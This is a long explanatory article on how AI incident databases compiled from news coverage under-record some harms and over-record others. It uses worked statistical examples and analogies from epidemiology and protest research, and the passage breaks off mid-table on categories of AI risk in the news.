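# Selection bias in AI incident databases compiled from press coverage

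## What AI incident databases are and how their figures are used

An artificial intelligence (AI) incident database is a public collection of events in which an AI system contributed to harming people, or nearly did. Engineers use these databases to find out what has gone wrong with systems like their own. Journalists and policymakers also use them to judge whether AI is doing more damage than it used to. The best-known databases take most of their material from news reports, so an event that no journalist wrote about is unlikely to be included.

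In late December 2025, an update to Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, let users turn photographs of real women and minors into sexualised images. In *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, TIME reporter Booth (2026) cited an estimate of 6,700 such images an hour. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked the chatbot, Britain's media regulator opened an investigation, and xAI restricted the image tool to paying subscribers. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Daniel Atherton (2026), lead editor of the AI Incident Database (AIID), listed the affair as Incident 1329, a single entry in the database regardless of how many people were in the pictures.

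Suppose a bank's credit-scoring model confuses two fields in the application form and turns down several hundred people who should have had a loan. Each of them gets a routine refusal and doesn't know about the others. If the bank ever finds the fault, it fixes it quietly. No reporter hears of it, so no database compiled from press coverage records it. This example is hypothetical, and almost has to be, because any real case that could be cited would already be public.

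### An aviation model without the reporting duty

The AI Incident Database opened to the public in November 2020. Its founder argued in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) that companies kept repeating the same mistakes because the field had no collective memory of them. The project started at the Partnership on AI, which is funded by technology companies and has both company and civil society representatives on its board. According to the database's own account of its governance, a separate organisation, the Responsible AI Collaborative, now runs it.

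McGregor had two models in mind. One was the American database of aviation accidents and incidents, which combines flight data with the findings of expert investigators. Deaths per passenger mile had fallen 81-fold since 1970, which McGregor attributed partly to the industry's habit of studying its own failures. The other was the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list in computer security, which gives each publicly known software flaw a number so that everyone discussing it can refer to the same thing.

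The AIID could copy the numbering, archive and search tools of aviation databases, but not their supply of cases. American law obliges the aviation industry to report its accidents and incidents. No general reporting duty covered AI systems, and the new database had no investigators, so it relied on the press. The AI Incident Database's *Initial Collection Methodology* states that the entries are events with "sufficient notoriety" to have reached the popular or research press, and that readers should take them as representative of "public incidents", not of everything known to have happened in the industry. Some reporting duties for AI developers now exist under the European Union's AI Act and a California law, but Booth notes that only the most serious or safety-critical incidents meet their thresholds.

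In an AI incident database, a report is a single article or document, and an incident is the event it describes. One incident can have many reports. In 2020, Incident 3, the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX 8, had 18. McGregor treated the number of reports as a rough measure of public interest and wrote that heavily reported incidents are "typically more damaging, more sensational, or both". Because an incident may draw many reports for being sensational rather than damaging, press attention is an uncertain guide to severity.

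The AI Incident Database's first collection held a little over 1,000 reports. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives totals of 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports, from data taken on 13 October 2025. On 21 September 2026, the newest entry on the database's front page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, was Incident 1697, and the newest report was number 7977. These are serial numbers, so the true totals may be somewhat lower.

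### The other collections

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a much larger database, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). Its software collects stories from a news-monitoring service that processes over 150,000 articles a day. Since November 2024, the OECD has used language models to select which stories count, replacing an older machine-learning system. In early December 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* showed about 19,660 incidents and hazards, more than ten times the AIID's total. Because both projects cover the same world, a gap that large has to come largely from differences in how they collect reports and what they include. The OECD aptly calls the tool an "automated media discourse monitor". The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* also acknowledges that the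 contents are probably only a subset of what happens worldwide.

AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) is a manually curated repository. It grew out of a list that Charlie Pownall, who worked in reputation management, was already keeping when McGregor wrote the AIID's founding paper. It includes public controversies and automated systems that are not strictly AI. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) used 1,478 of its entries. They also mention a classification of harms that drew on more than 2,000 AIAAIC incidents, which is a better guide to the repository's size.

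Popchanovska and colleagues pooled 9,705 entries from all three collections to study how organisations respond to AI failures, and they kept entries that duplicated each other across collections. The duplicates may matter little for that purpose, but the total would mislead as a count of harms, since a famous case could appear three times and an obscure one once.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker classifies incidents from the AIID and gathers none of its own. It began as a proof of concept by Simon Mylius, then a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, who used a language model to sort the AIID's reports by type of risk and severity of harm (Mylius, 2025, *Scalable AI Incident Classification*). The tracker now belongs to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, and the firm Arcola AI runs the software. In November 2026 the tracker covered 1,600 AIID incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's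 *How is AI harming us?*. Any event missing from the AIID is also missing from the tracker, so agreement between their charts is not independent confirmation.

### What counts as an incident

The AI Incident Database's statement of scope is a single sentence. The OECD's definition took an expert group and runs to several clauses.

| | AIID | OECD (for AIM) |
|---|---|---|
| Core of the definition | "harms or near harms realized in the real world" through the deployment of AI systems | An event, or series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, directly or indirectly |
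| Near harm | An incident | An AI hazard, if it could plausibly have led to an incident |
| Harm that has not happened but plausibly could | Outside the statement of scope | An AI hazard |
| Kinds of harm | The statement lists none | Injury or harm to health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; harm to property, communities or the environment |

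The hazard category makes a big difference to what the monitor's headline figure of 19,660 counts. In early December 2026, one of the newest entries was about a South Korean pupil who had used a hidden camera and AI to cheat in exams, which the software labelled an incident. Another, listed as a hazard, was about a speech at a conference in Doha in which the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, said that AI posed catastrophic risks. Each entry adds one to the total.

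The distinction between incidents and hazards is also not always clear in practice. In Taiwan, a swindler used AI-generated photographs to ask an 81-year-old man for money, and bank staff and police intervened before he lost any. This looks like a hazard under the OECD's wording, but the OECD's software classified it as an incident, while describing the harm as "narrowly averted". The AIID's phrase "near harms" would easily have covered the case.

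Both definitions use the event as their unit, but some harm does not come in events. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* gives the example of labour displacement, which builds up across many occasions, so a severity rating for single incidents will miss it. It is also unclear whether the imaginary bank's several hundred refusals would count as one incident, several hundred, or none.

### How the counts become evidence of rising harm

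The AIID's yearly totals reach many readers through the AI Index, Stanford University's annual report on the state of AI. The security firm RockCyber, citing the Index, reports that the database recorded 233 incidents in 2024, a record and 56.4% more than the year before, and 362 in 2025, a further rise of about 55%. RockCyber warned that a rise in so broad a count does not necessarily mean a matching rise in any one risk. The organisation Globaia compared the 362 incidents with yearly totals below 100 before 2022 and presented the difference as a rise, without a similar warning.

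In January 2026 Booth opened the TIME article with a similar series, in which reports of AI incidents rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024 and the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the 2024 total. Atherton, whom Booth interviewed, said that the rise partly reflects closer media scrutiny of AI, which would make the counts overstate the growth in incidents. Atherton also said that journalists cover only some of the harm that people experience, which would make the totals too low. The counts alone do not show how large either error is.

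On 2 February 2026, in the roundup that listed the Grok affair, Atherton surveyed 108 new entries and headed one passage "Deepfake-enabled fraud is now a default business model". (A deepfake is a synthetic imitation of a real person's face or voice.) The passage described a recurring scam, found in Thailand, Sweden, Australia, Greece and elsewhere, in which a fake politician or celebrity recommends an investment. Four days later, as Abraham and colleagues recount, the Guardian ran the headline "Deepfake fraud taking place on an industrial scale, study finds". The trade publication TechCentral.ie followed on 9 February with *Deepfake fraud is increasingly widespread, according to study* (2026). The "study" consisted of an editor reading through a batch of entries and writing down what came up most. To Abraham and colleagues, who include McGregor, the use of that word for a blog post was a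 sign of how much the public wants such conclusions, and of the responsibility of whoever issues them.

In *The era of ‘seeing is believing’ is over*, the chief executive of a software company, Tallant, later cited the 108 new entries in a warning about AI scams and called them probably the tip of the iceberg. But the 108 covered incidents of every kind, including a clarinet that a school's surveillance system mistook for a gun, a cat that a driverless car reportedly ran over, and a textbook on machine learning with invented citations. They also hadn't all happened in those three months, since one dated from February 2020.

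The claim about fraud could still be true, and the batch supports the view that the same trick is used in many countries. The batch's best evidence of scale is a single entry on advertisements that reportedly cost 5,000 Swedish investors 500 million kronor. That entry counts as one incident, as does the entry about the clarinet.

The OECD says on its monitor's front page that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have gone down as a share of all AI news. This can happen when incident stories increase but other stories about AI increase faster. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) also describes coverage, tracking how it shifts among 14 themes.

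### Selection bias and three related terms

Selection bias is error that arises because the recorded cases differ systematically from all the cases that occurred. Collecting more data in the same way will not correct it. If a database draws only on news reports, one ten times as large will have ten times as many widely covered incidents, such as those involving Grok, but will still omit incidents at a bank that the press never reported.

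The inclusion probability of a kind of harm is the chance that an instance of it becomes a database entry. It was close to one for the Grok affair and close to zero for the bank's error, and it can change while the harm itself stays the same. Atherton (2026) gives an example in the *AI Incident Roundup* for May to July. Reports of manipulated media around an election in Kosovo prompted a closer look at the local press, and then a search for older cases that had received little or no attention abroad. This raised the inclusion probability of a Kosovar deepfake, and at least fifteen of the 148 new entries in that batch concern Kosovo as a result. Atherton warned readers not to take such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs in a country.

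Exposure is the amount of use in which harm could occur, such as miles driven, users or conversations, and the harm rate is the number of harms per unit of exposure. If twice as many people talk to a chatbot and each conversation is as risky as before, the harms will roughly double while the harm rate stays the same. The rate is the better measure of whether the chatbot has become more dangerous, though the total may well be more useful for planning support for the people it hurts.

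Abraham and colleagues identify three factors that affect a raw count of incidents: the harm rate, the exposure, and people's readiness to notice and report. A rise in any of them can increase the count. They could look up the exposure for driverless cars, because California records the miles that such cars drive there, but for deepfakes they had to estimate it from the number of stars that users of the code-sharing site GitHub had given to eight popular pieces of software.

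## How selective recording distorts counts, severity and comparisons

Several things have to happen before a harm is noticed, reported and entered in a database. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes a funnel of six filters. The table follows two cases through it: a fatal crash of a driverless car, and the hypothetical bank whose credit model wrongly turned down several hundred people.

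| Filter | What has to happen | Fatal driverless-car crash | The bank's wrong refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The harm occurs and someone can notice it | Witnesses and police see it | Each applicant sees one routine refusal |
| Attribution | Someone recognises an AI failure | The car had no driver | Applicants assume they did not qualify |
| Recording | Someone makes a record, and it survives | Police file a report | Perhaps a line in a software log |
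| Disclosure | The record reaches someone who reports it | A regulator investigates and reporters follow | The bank has reasons to keep quiet |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | Dozens of articles give it dozens of chances | There is no article to pick up |
| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | It clearly does | Someone must decide whether this is one incident or hundreds |

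Mengesha and colleagues put the crash among the harms with a high inclusion probability. Their example of a harm with a low inclusion probability is similar to the bank case. It is a credit-scoring model that gives lower scores to people from certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country.

The order of the filters can vary. For example, a coroner may record a death months before a relative reads the chat logs and connects the death with a chatbot. The order doesn't change the arithmetic, because an incident must pass all six filters to become an entry.

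### How small losses multiply

Each filter's pass rate is the share of cases that get through it, out of those that passed the earlier filters. The inclusion probability is the product of the six pass rates. This holds even if the same harms are less likely to pass several of the filters, as will often happen. For example, a victim who speaks no English and has no lawyer is less likely to find a reporter, and any resulting story is less likely to reach a database that works mostly in English.

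Suppose one kind of harm has a 90% chance of passing each of the six filters, and another has a 50% chance. The database would then record 53% of cases of the first kind (0.9⁶) and 1.6% of the second (0.5⁶). The first kind is less than twice as likely to pass any single filter, but 34 times as likely to be recorded.

A database can do only so much about this problem, because its editors and software have some control over capture and scope but very little over the other filters. If capture and scope worked perfectly, a harm with a 50% chance of passing each filter would see its inclusion probability rise from 1.6% to 6.3%. Capture at the AIID is far from perfect, since *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) describes the incidents people submit to it as a very small fraction of those in the media.

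Disease counts also lose cases at each step between infection and official report, and epidemiologists sometimes work backwards from reported cases to estimate total infections. Gibbons, Mangen and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring underreporting and under-ascertainment in infectious disease datasets*, give a worked example in which 90% of infected people have symptoms, 60% of those seek care, and doctors report 55% of those who do. About 30% of infections therefore reach the authorities, and each reported case stands for about 3.4 infections. They could do the same for real diseases because surveys of the general population had measured the steps. Even so, they found that the right correction factor often differs by disease, country, age and sex, so no single multiplier works for all cases. Most of the corresponding steps for AI harms have not been measured.

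### Why entries can rise while harm stays the same

For one kind of harm in one period,

expected entries = exposure × harm rate × inclusion probability

The first two terms multiply to the number of harms that happened. (The formula assumes one entry per harm. Duplicates would push the count up further.) Comparing two periods means dividing one such product by the other:

entries₂ / entries₁ = (exposure₂ / exposure₁) × (harm rate₂ / harm rate₁) × (inclusion₂ / inclusion₁)

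Suppose a chatbot harms 10,000 people in one year and 2% of those harms enter the database, making 200 entries. The next year, twice as many people use it, an update halves its harm rate, and greater press interest raises inclusion to 3%. The chatbot again harms 10,000 people, yet the database gains 300 entries, 50% more than the year before. These figures are invented, but the rise is about the size of the yearly increases that Booth reported. Entries would also rise by 50% if use doubled, the harm rate fell to a quarter and inclusion tripled, even though the number of harms would have halved.

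Knowing the exposure helps only partly. In the first version of the example, entries per user fall by 25%, while the harm rate falls by 50%. If the inclusion rate had tripled, entries per user would have risen by 50% even though the chatbot had become safer.

Mengesha and colleagues use logarithms to express the change in the harm rate as the change in harms minus the change in exposure. If an analyst counts database entries instead of harms, any change in the share of harms that the databases include is added to the estimated change in the harm rate. The researchers avoid this by estimating harms from other sources where they can and using the databases for a lower bound.

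Selective recording does not distort a comparison between two periods if the inclusion rate is the same in both, even if it is low, because the ratio of the two rates is then one and drops out. The CDC, the American public health agency, says in its guidance on disease surveillance that a system that misses many cases can still follow a trend if the share it detects stays reasonably constant. Mengesha and colleagues likewise argue that stable biases cancel between periods, provided that the analyst keeps to a fixed measurement protocol.

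A fixed protocol, however, keeps only the last steps of the selection process constant. It does not affect how many reporters cover AI or whether a grieving family thinks to check a phone. The CDC lists greater awareness of a problem and new surveillance methods among the things that change a system's sensitivity, and both apply here. The OECD changed its method when it switched to language models in November 2024, so comparisons across that date need particular care.

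*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI systems, describes two opposing changes in how incidents are reported, which won't necessarily cancel out. When AI attracts more public attention, people report more incidents. Because attention and use grow together, the number of entries will seem to follow use more closely than the actual harms do. As AI becomes routine, each incident may get less coverage, which increases underreporting.

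Inclusion can also rise without any deliberate change, as ecologists have found. Many wildlife surveys count dens or nests and compare the totals from year to year. Gervasi, Brøseth and colleagues (2014), in *The risks of learning*, simulated a population that shrank by 5% a year while observers kept their effort constant. The observers rechecked places where they had found dens before, so they missed fewer each year. The counts suggested a growing population for the first several years, and the estimates took between six and 13 years to become accurate, depending on how easily observers found new dens. Editors of incident databases learn similarly. Once they know which local outlets cover deepfakes in Kosovo, they can find the next case more easily.

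Better detection can raise the count most when a database holds a small share of all cases. A database that holds 90% of cases can grow by at most a ninth this way, while one that holds 1.6% could grow to about 64 times its size without any increase in actual harm.

### Why the recorded cases look worse

Harms in the same year also differ in how likely they are to be included, and severity is an obvious reason. Suppose AI systems cause 10,000 harms, of which 1% are fatal, 9% serious and 90% minor. The figures in this table are again invented.

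| Severity | Harms | Inclusion probability | Expected entries | Share of entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal | 100 | 50% | 50 | 69% |
| Serious | 900 | 2% | 18 | 25% |
| Minor | 9,000 | 0.05% | 4.5 | 6% |
| Total | 10,000 | 0.7% | 72.5 | 100% |

More than two thirds of the cases in the database would be fatal, when the true figure is one in a hundred, even if every entry were accurate. This distortion depends on the ratios between the three inclusion probabilities, so doubling all three would double the number of entries without changing the proportions.

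Food poisoning provides a real example. Scallan Walter, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Foodborne Illness Acquired in the United States*, adjusted the official counts to include people who never saw a doctor or were never tested. For Enteritidis, a common type of salmonella, they multiplied confirmed illnesses by about 39 but hospital admissions by only 1.5, because hospital patients are far more likely to be tested. About 28% of laboratory-confirmed patients had been admitted to hospital, compared with 1% of the estimated 297,000 people who caught Enteritidis from food in the United States each year.

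Invasive listeria shows no such shift. Because nearly everyone who has it becomes very ill, Scallan Walter and colleagues assumed that the system misses mild and severe cases equally, and they multiplied both illnesses and hospital admissions by 1.7. Outside pregnancy, about 87% of confirmed patients were admitted, and the share stayed about the same after correction. An AI incident database could likewise represent severity fairly for a kind of harm that is always grave, or that is equally newsworthy whether mild or severe.

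When inclusion depends on severity, a total that mixes kinds of harm can also misrepresent the trend over time, even if every inclusion probability stays fixed. Suppose that in the following year fatal harms in the table rise from 100 to 150, minor ones fall from 9,000 to 4,000, and the rest stay the same. Total harms fall from 10,000 to 5,050, but expected entries rise from 72.5 to 95 because a fatal harm is a thousand times as likely to be recorded as a minor one. A stable bias therefore reliably cancels out of comparisons over time only for a single kind of harm or a mix whose proportions do not change.

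The reverse can happen too. If reporters took more interest in minor harms and the share of those harms in the database rose tenfold, to 0.5%, the original 10,000 harms would yield 113 entries, 44% of them for fatal harms. An analyst might conclude that AI harm had become more common and less deadly, when only the coverage had changed.

The economist Charles Manski developed a way to calculate how far the true severity could be from the recorded one without assuming anything about the missing cases. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) proposes using it on incident data. The lower bound treats all the missing cases as non-fatal, and the upper bound treats them all as fatal. If 69% of recorded cases are fatal and a tenth of all cases are missing, the true fatal share lies between 62% and 72%. If half are missing, it lies between 34% and 84%. In the table's example,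 more than 99% are missing, and the range runs from 0.5% to 99.8%, which includes the true value of 1% but rules out almost nothing. Narrowing the range requires outside information about what the database missed.

### Comparing products

Suppose two chatbots are equally safe, each harming one user in 1,000 a year. The first is well known and has ten million users, so it harms 10,000 people a year. The second has one million users and harms 1,000. If 2% of the first chatbot's harms become database entries, but only 0.2% of the second's do because fewer reporters have heard of it, the database will contain 200 entries for the first and two for the second, a ratio of 100 to 1.

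Dividing by the number of users, the usual remedy, still leaves the famous product with 20 entries per million users and the other with two, so the famous product looks ten times as dangerous. This gap comes entirely from the difference in how often the two products' incidents enter the database, which has no field that would reveal it.

Readers can easily mistake a table of incidents by company for a safety ranking. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) lists the AIID's leading deployers, from Tesla with 39 incidents, Facebook with 36 and Google with 28 down to the driverless-taxi company Cruise with 12. These figures are useful as a tally of entries, but a safety ranking would have to account for exposure, and miles driven, posts and searches have no common unit. Fourth place, with 23 incidents, went to "unknown", so those incidents are not counted against the companies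 that deployed the systems.

*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that companies disclose to American investors. In its sample, only Alphabet, Google's parent, is linked to more incidents than OpenAI. The paper acknowledges that databases built on media coverage over-represent large, English-speaking companies. OpenAI's high count may reflect its products, its very large number of users or the attention it gets, and the count alone cannot show how much each contributes.

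*Quantifying Automation Risk* suggests using the E-value to measure how strong a bias would have to be to explain away a difference between products. For a tenfold difference in risk, the E-value is about 19.5, so a hidden factor would need to be linked that strongly to both the choice of product and the harm. But statisticians designed the E-value for hidden common causes, not unequal recording. A tenfold difference in how often incidents are recorded is enough by itself to produce a tenfold difference in entries, so the E-value would make the ranking look more secure than it is.

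### Correlations that exist only in the database

Selection can distort patterns among the recorded cases as well as totals. For example, it can distort a comparison of how severe the harms from little-known and famous products are. *Collider scope* (Munafò, Tilling and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the reason with two coins and a bell that rings if either lands heads. The coins don't influence each other, but they are correlated among the tosses that ring the bell, because anyone who hears the bell and sees one tail knows that the other coin is a head.

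If a database includes a case only when it is severe or involves a famous product, it can make severity and fame look related even when they are not. In the following illustration, 10,000 harms occur, a fifth involve famous products, and 10% are severe whether or not the product is famous.

| | Famous products | Little-known products |
|---|---|---|
| All harms | 2,000, of which 200 severe (10%) | 8,000, of which 800 severe (10%) |
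| Entries if a case needs severity or fame | 2,000, of which 200 severe (10%) | 800, of which 800 severe (100%) |
| Entries if severity and fame each multiply the chance | 280, of which 100 severe (36%) | 112, of which 40 severe (36%) |

Under the either-or rule, the database omits minor failures of little-known products. All the recorded harms from these products are therefore severe, compared with a tenth of those from famous products. A reader who concluded from this difference that obscure developers make more dangerous systems would be wrong.

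The table's last row uses a different rule, in which a minor harm from a little-known product has a 1% chance of entering the database, severity multiplies that chance by five, and fame multiplies it by ten. Severe cases are still over-represented, at 36% instead of 10%, but equally so for famous and little-known products, so no false correlation between fame and severity appears. Gkatzionis, Seaman and colleagues (2025) prove the general result in *Relationship between collider bias and interactions on the log-additive scale*. When two characteristics each multiply the chance of selection independently, selection leaves the odds ratio between them unchanged. (Here, the odds ratio is the number of severe cases per non-severe case among famous products, divided by the same figure for little-known ones.) When one characteristic changes the multiplying effect of the other, selection distorts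 the odds ratio by a factor that depends on the size of that interaction.

The protection does not extend to ratios of percentages. If 20% of harms from famous products and 10% of harms from other products were truly severe, the recorded percentages under the last row's rule would be 56% and 36%. The odds ratio would still be 2.25, but the ratio of the percentages would fall from 2 to about 1.6.

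Real press coverage probably falls somewhere between the two rules. A fatal robotaxi crash would make the news whoever built the car, so fame can add little to its chance of coverage, whereas a chatbot's silly answer makes the news only if the chatbot is well known. Fame would then matter more for minor harms than for severe ones, and this interaction would make little-known products look more dangerous than they are. Extra coverage of deaths involving famous products would have the opposite effect.

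Effects of this kind turn up in carefully run studies. Munafò and colleagues looked at a large group of British mothers and children, and at a smaller study of 1,018 mother-child pairs drawn from it. Mothers who smoked were less likely to be in the smaller study, and mothers with degrees were more likely. A mother's genetic tendency to smoke was not visibly associated with having a degree in the full group, but the two were associated in the smaller study, with an odds ratio of 1.2. The researchers could see that the association was suspect because they had the full group to compare, whereas most users of an incident database have no full set of incidents to check against.

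### What reweighting can and cannot repair

Survey statisticians often correct an unbalanced sample by giving each case a weight of one divided by its inclusion probability. In the severity table, each fatal entry would count as two harms, each serious entry as 50 and each minor entry as 2,000. The 50 fatal entries would then represent 100 deaths, the 18 serious entries 900 harms and the 4.5 minor entries 9,000 harms, which add up to the original 10,000.

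This works because the probabilities were invented for the example and are therefore known. If the analyst believed that minor harms had a 0.1% chance of entry instead of 0.05%, the estimate of minor harms would fall by half and the total would be 5,500. The result is also fragile. At 0.05%, each minor entry has a weight of 2,000, so one extra article about a trivial mishap would add 2,000 harms to the estimate.

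In practice, statisticians have to estimate the weights. *Comments on "Statistical inference with non-probability survey samples"* summarises four assumptions this requires, which the statistician Changbao Wu had set out. The recorded characteristics must account for who gets into the sample. Every member of the population must have some chance of getting in (positivity). Members must enter independently. A random survey must also have measured the same characteristics, so that the sample has something to match.

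All four are problems for incident databases. They may list a harm's type and the company involved, but seldom whether the victim had a lawyer or was good at getting publicity, so two harms that look alike in the data could have had very different chances of being recorded. One widely covered case also prompts reporters to look for others, so cases are not recorded independently. No random survey of AI harms in general exists to match the databases against, although surveys of particular harms could fill part of the gap.

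*Weighting a Census as a Non-Probability Sample* (2026) treats the people reached by Uruguay's 2023 census as an incomplete sample and estimates each person's chance of being in it from characteristics such as age, sex and place. This is possible because such information exists for the whole population, or at least for defined groups, including the people the census missed, but nobody has an equivalent list of AI harms.

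Even with good information, weighting works only if the model for the weights is right. Gkatzionis and colleagues warn that researchers commonly estimate weights with a simple model that leaves out interactions, even though interactions create the false correlations. Weights that treated severity and fame separately would therefore not correct the either-or database in the table.

Reweighting would not correct that database. Every case in it had a probability of one of being recorded, so each case's correct weight is one. The 7,200 minor harms from little-known products had a probability of zero, so they have no entries that could be given more weight, and little-known products would still look uniformly dangerous.

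In *Author's response to comments*, Wu treats a failure of positivity, where some units have no chance of being included, as at least as serious as a failure to record what drives selection, and sees the two as connected. Chen, Li and Wu (2023), in *Dealing with undercoverage for non-probability survey samples*, distinguish gaps that arise by chance from fixed ones. Existing methods can handle chance gaps, where everyone had some probability of taking part. Fixed gaps may be small in ordinary surveys, where *Machine learning methods for finite population parameter estimation in survey sampling* (2026) mentions a small fraction of "hardcore nonrespondents" who will effectively never answer. Among AI harms, those with effectively no chance of being recorded could well be the majority.

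*On valid descriptive inference from non-probability sample* (2018) points out that when some units had no chance of inclusion, extending the results to them rests on belief rather than evidence. For AI harms, the belief that unrecorded cases resemble recorded ones is hard to defend, because cases often go unrecorded precisely because they are different. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that growing dependence on a chatbot or subtle persuasion by one seldom produces a distinct event that anyone could report. A sample of lawsuits and emergencies therefore provides little information about how common such dependence is, however the sample is weighted.

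An analyst also cannot tell from the database alone whether a kind of harm is impossible to record or just unlikely to be recorded. If 900 minor harms each have a 0.05% chance of being recorded, there is a 64% chance that none of them appears, and the database would look the same if they could never have been recorded. Mengesha and colleagues recommend population surveys and data from the companies that run the systems for harms too diffuse or private for anyone to report one by one.

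## Why the press covers some AI harms and not others

Two of the 148 entries that the AIID added between May and July 2026 concern missing dogs in Florida. In both cases, which appear in Atherton's roundup, scammers used AI-generated images of the dog to ask its owners for a vet's fee. Another of the 148 concerns pricing software that allegedly helped petrol stations in California coordinate higher prices. If the allegation is true, a very large number of drivers each paid a little more, and few of them would have noticed.

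Oliver and Myers (1999), in *How Events Enter the Public Sphere*, list the criteria that journalism students usually learn for judging a story: how many people it affects and how badly, human drama, conflict, the unusual, timeliness, and closeness to the audience. The petrol prices affected more people, but the story about the dogs is stronger on nearly every other criterion.

### How news values sort AI harms

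A news story needs something that has just happened. A robotaxi crash has a date and a place, whereas a lending model that is slightly too harsh on certain postcodes is no more newsworthy this week than last. *From Protest to Agenda-Building* (Smith, McCarthy and colleagues, 2001) describes the same difficulty for campaigners on poverty and racial injustice, who have to explain why a chronic problem deserves more attention today than it did yesterday. Campaigners often solve this by staging an event. Slow AI harms also tend to reach the news through an event, such as a lawsuit or a published study. The OECD's monitor, for example, has a single entry, dated 1 December 2026, for data centres across the United States that had displaced farmland, polluted water and raised farmers' energy costs.

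Because the press favors unusual events, it
underreports common harms almost by definition. The AIID's summer batch includes a Morse code message that reportedly got a trading bot linked to Grok to transfer $200,000 in digital tokens. An ordinary phishing email written with a chatbot is much less likely to make the news, and each one becomes less newsworthy as their number grows.

A story with human drama needs a person whom readers can picture. The dog owners had names, a pet and a sum of money. The chat platform Discord reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake when its moderation software misjudged harmless images, and that is also a single database entry. With a biased hiring or credit model, it may be impossible to say which rejected applicants would have succeeded under a fair one, so reporters may have no victim to interview even if the total harm is large. Other victims know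 what happened to them but have good reason to keep it out of the press, such as people whose classmates have shared fake nude pictures of them.

Conflict helped make the Hollywood strikes one of the most heavily reported AI stories about work. *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?* (Ledford, 2025) searched the OECD's monitor for American cases from January 2023 to August 2024 that affected workers, and found 600, concentrated in arts and entertainment. Ledford warned that relying on news reports risks giving such industries too much weight, because reporters covered the strikes heavily whatever the industry's exposure to AI harm. In the AIID, a search for "scheduling" found six incidents, all about software that sets workers' shifts, though far more people presumably work shifts than license their likenesses to film studios.

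Reporters also need evidence they can show or check. A deepfake is itself evidence, and a disturbing chatbot conversation leaves a transcript, but a rejected loan applicant has only a form letter. When a lawyer files a brief with invented citations, the brief is usually public and anyone can look up the cited cases. This may help explain why 19 of the 148 summer entries concern errors in court filings, policy papers, journalism and similar records.

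### Demonstrations, where police records allow a check

No full list of AI harms exists to test these tendencies against. Sociologists have been able to test them on demonstrations, because police record demonstrations whether or not reporters attend.

*Images of protest* (McCarthy, McPhail and Smith, 1996) compared police records of demonstrations in Washington in 1982 and 1991 with coverage in the New York Times, the Washington Post and three national television networks. The best predictors of coverage were the size of the demonstration and how well its subject fitted an issue the media were already following. A German article on Washington demonstrations in the same two years, *Selektionskriterien in der Berichterstattung von Fernsehen und Zeitungen*, counts 1,209 officially approved demonstrations in 1982 and 1,856 in 1991. More than half had fewer than 25 participants, and most received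 no national coverage. Violence, or the prospect of it, made coverage more likely.

The German article also found that the selection criteria stayed fairly stable between the two years while the favoured subjects changed. In 1991, for example, a protest was more likely to be covered if it was about the Gulf War. A harm's chance of entering an AI database can therefore change from year to year even if newsrooms keep the same criteria. A chatbot failure is more likely to make the news in a month when many reporters are already writing about chatbots. McCarthy and colleagues found signs that television had become more dependent on such cycles of attention by 1991.

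Oliver and Myers looked at a wider range of events, including parades and block parties, in one small American city. Police records for one year contained 382 public events, and the local newspapers covered 32% of them. The newspapers favoured events that were large, took place in central locations or had business sponsors. Conflict also generally raised the chance of coverage, even among events of similar size and form. The police had been selective too in which events they recorded, so the newspapers may have covered less than 32% of all events.

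The press probably covers a smaller share of AI harms than of public events. Experienced event organisers write press releases, call reporters and plan the day with coverage in mind. A bank with a faulty credit model has every reason to avoid coverage, and its customers don't know that they have a story. If two thirds of the recorded events in a small city went unreported even though some organisers sought coverage, the unreported share of AI harms could easily be much larger.

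Reporters also tend to focus on an event more than the problem behind it. Smith and colleagues rated 635 media accounts of the Washington protests and judged 34% to be mainly about the event and 24% mainly about the issue. Most of the rest were a mixture. Coverage focused more on the event when there were arrests, violence or counter-demonstrations. If reporters treat AI in the same way, they will describe what happened in the most dramatic cases in detail, but say less about the conditions that produced it.

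Researchers disagree about whether newspaper data are good enough to study protest. Ortiz, Myers and colleagues (2005), in *Where Do We Stand with Newspaper Data?*, reviewed three decades of work and concluded that they often aren't. A review by Earl and colleagues the year before had found the data largely sound for researchers who took care. Ortiz and colleagues were pessimistic mainly because the bias varies between newspapers, places and periods, so a correction worked out for one may increase the bias in another. Even the day of the week can matter, since an event on a busy news day competes with more stories for coverage.

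They also point out that cycles of attention are hard to correct for, because researchers can often identify them only from the newspapers that the cycles are supposed to have distorted. Dividing a count of AI incidents by the amount of AI news would be circular in the same way. That amount reflects product launches and share prices as well as reporters' interest in harm. AI seems a worse case than protest, because the technology and the public's interest in it have both changed so quickly.

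### Which AI risks make the news

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected English-language news articles about AI from January 2022 to October 2024. They used a language model, GPT-4o, to summarise and categorise the negative effects each article described. Their final sample had 16,312 articles from 27 countries.

| Kind of risk | Examples | Share of articles |
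|---|---|---|
| Societal | Job losses, financial instability, political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy violations, discrimination, copyright infringement | 32.9% |
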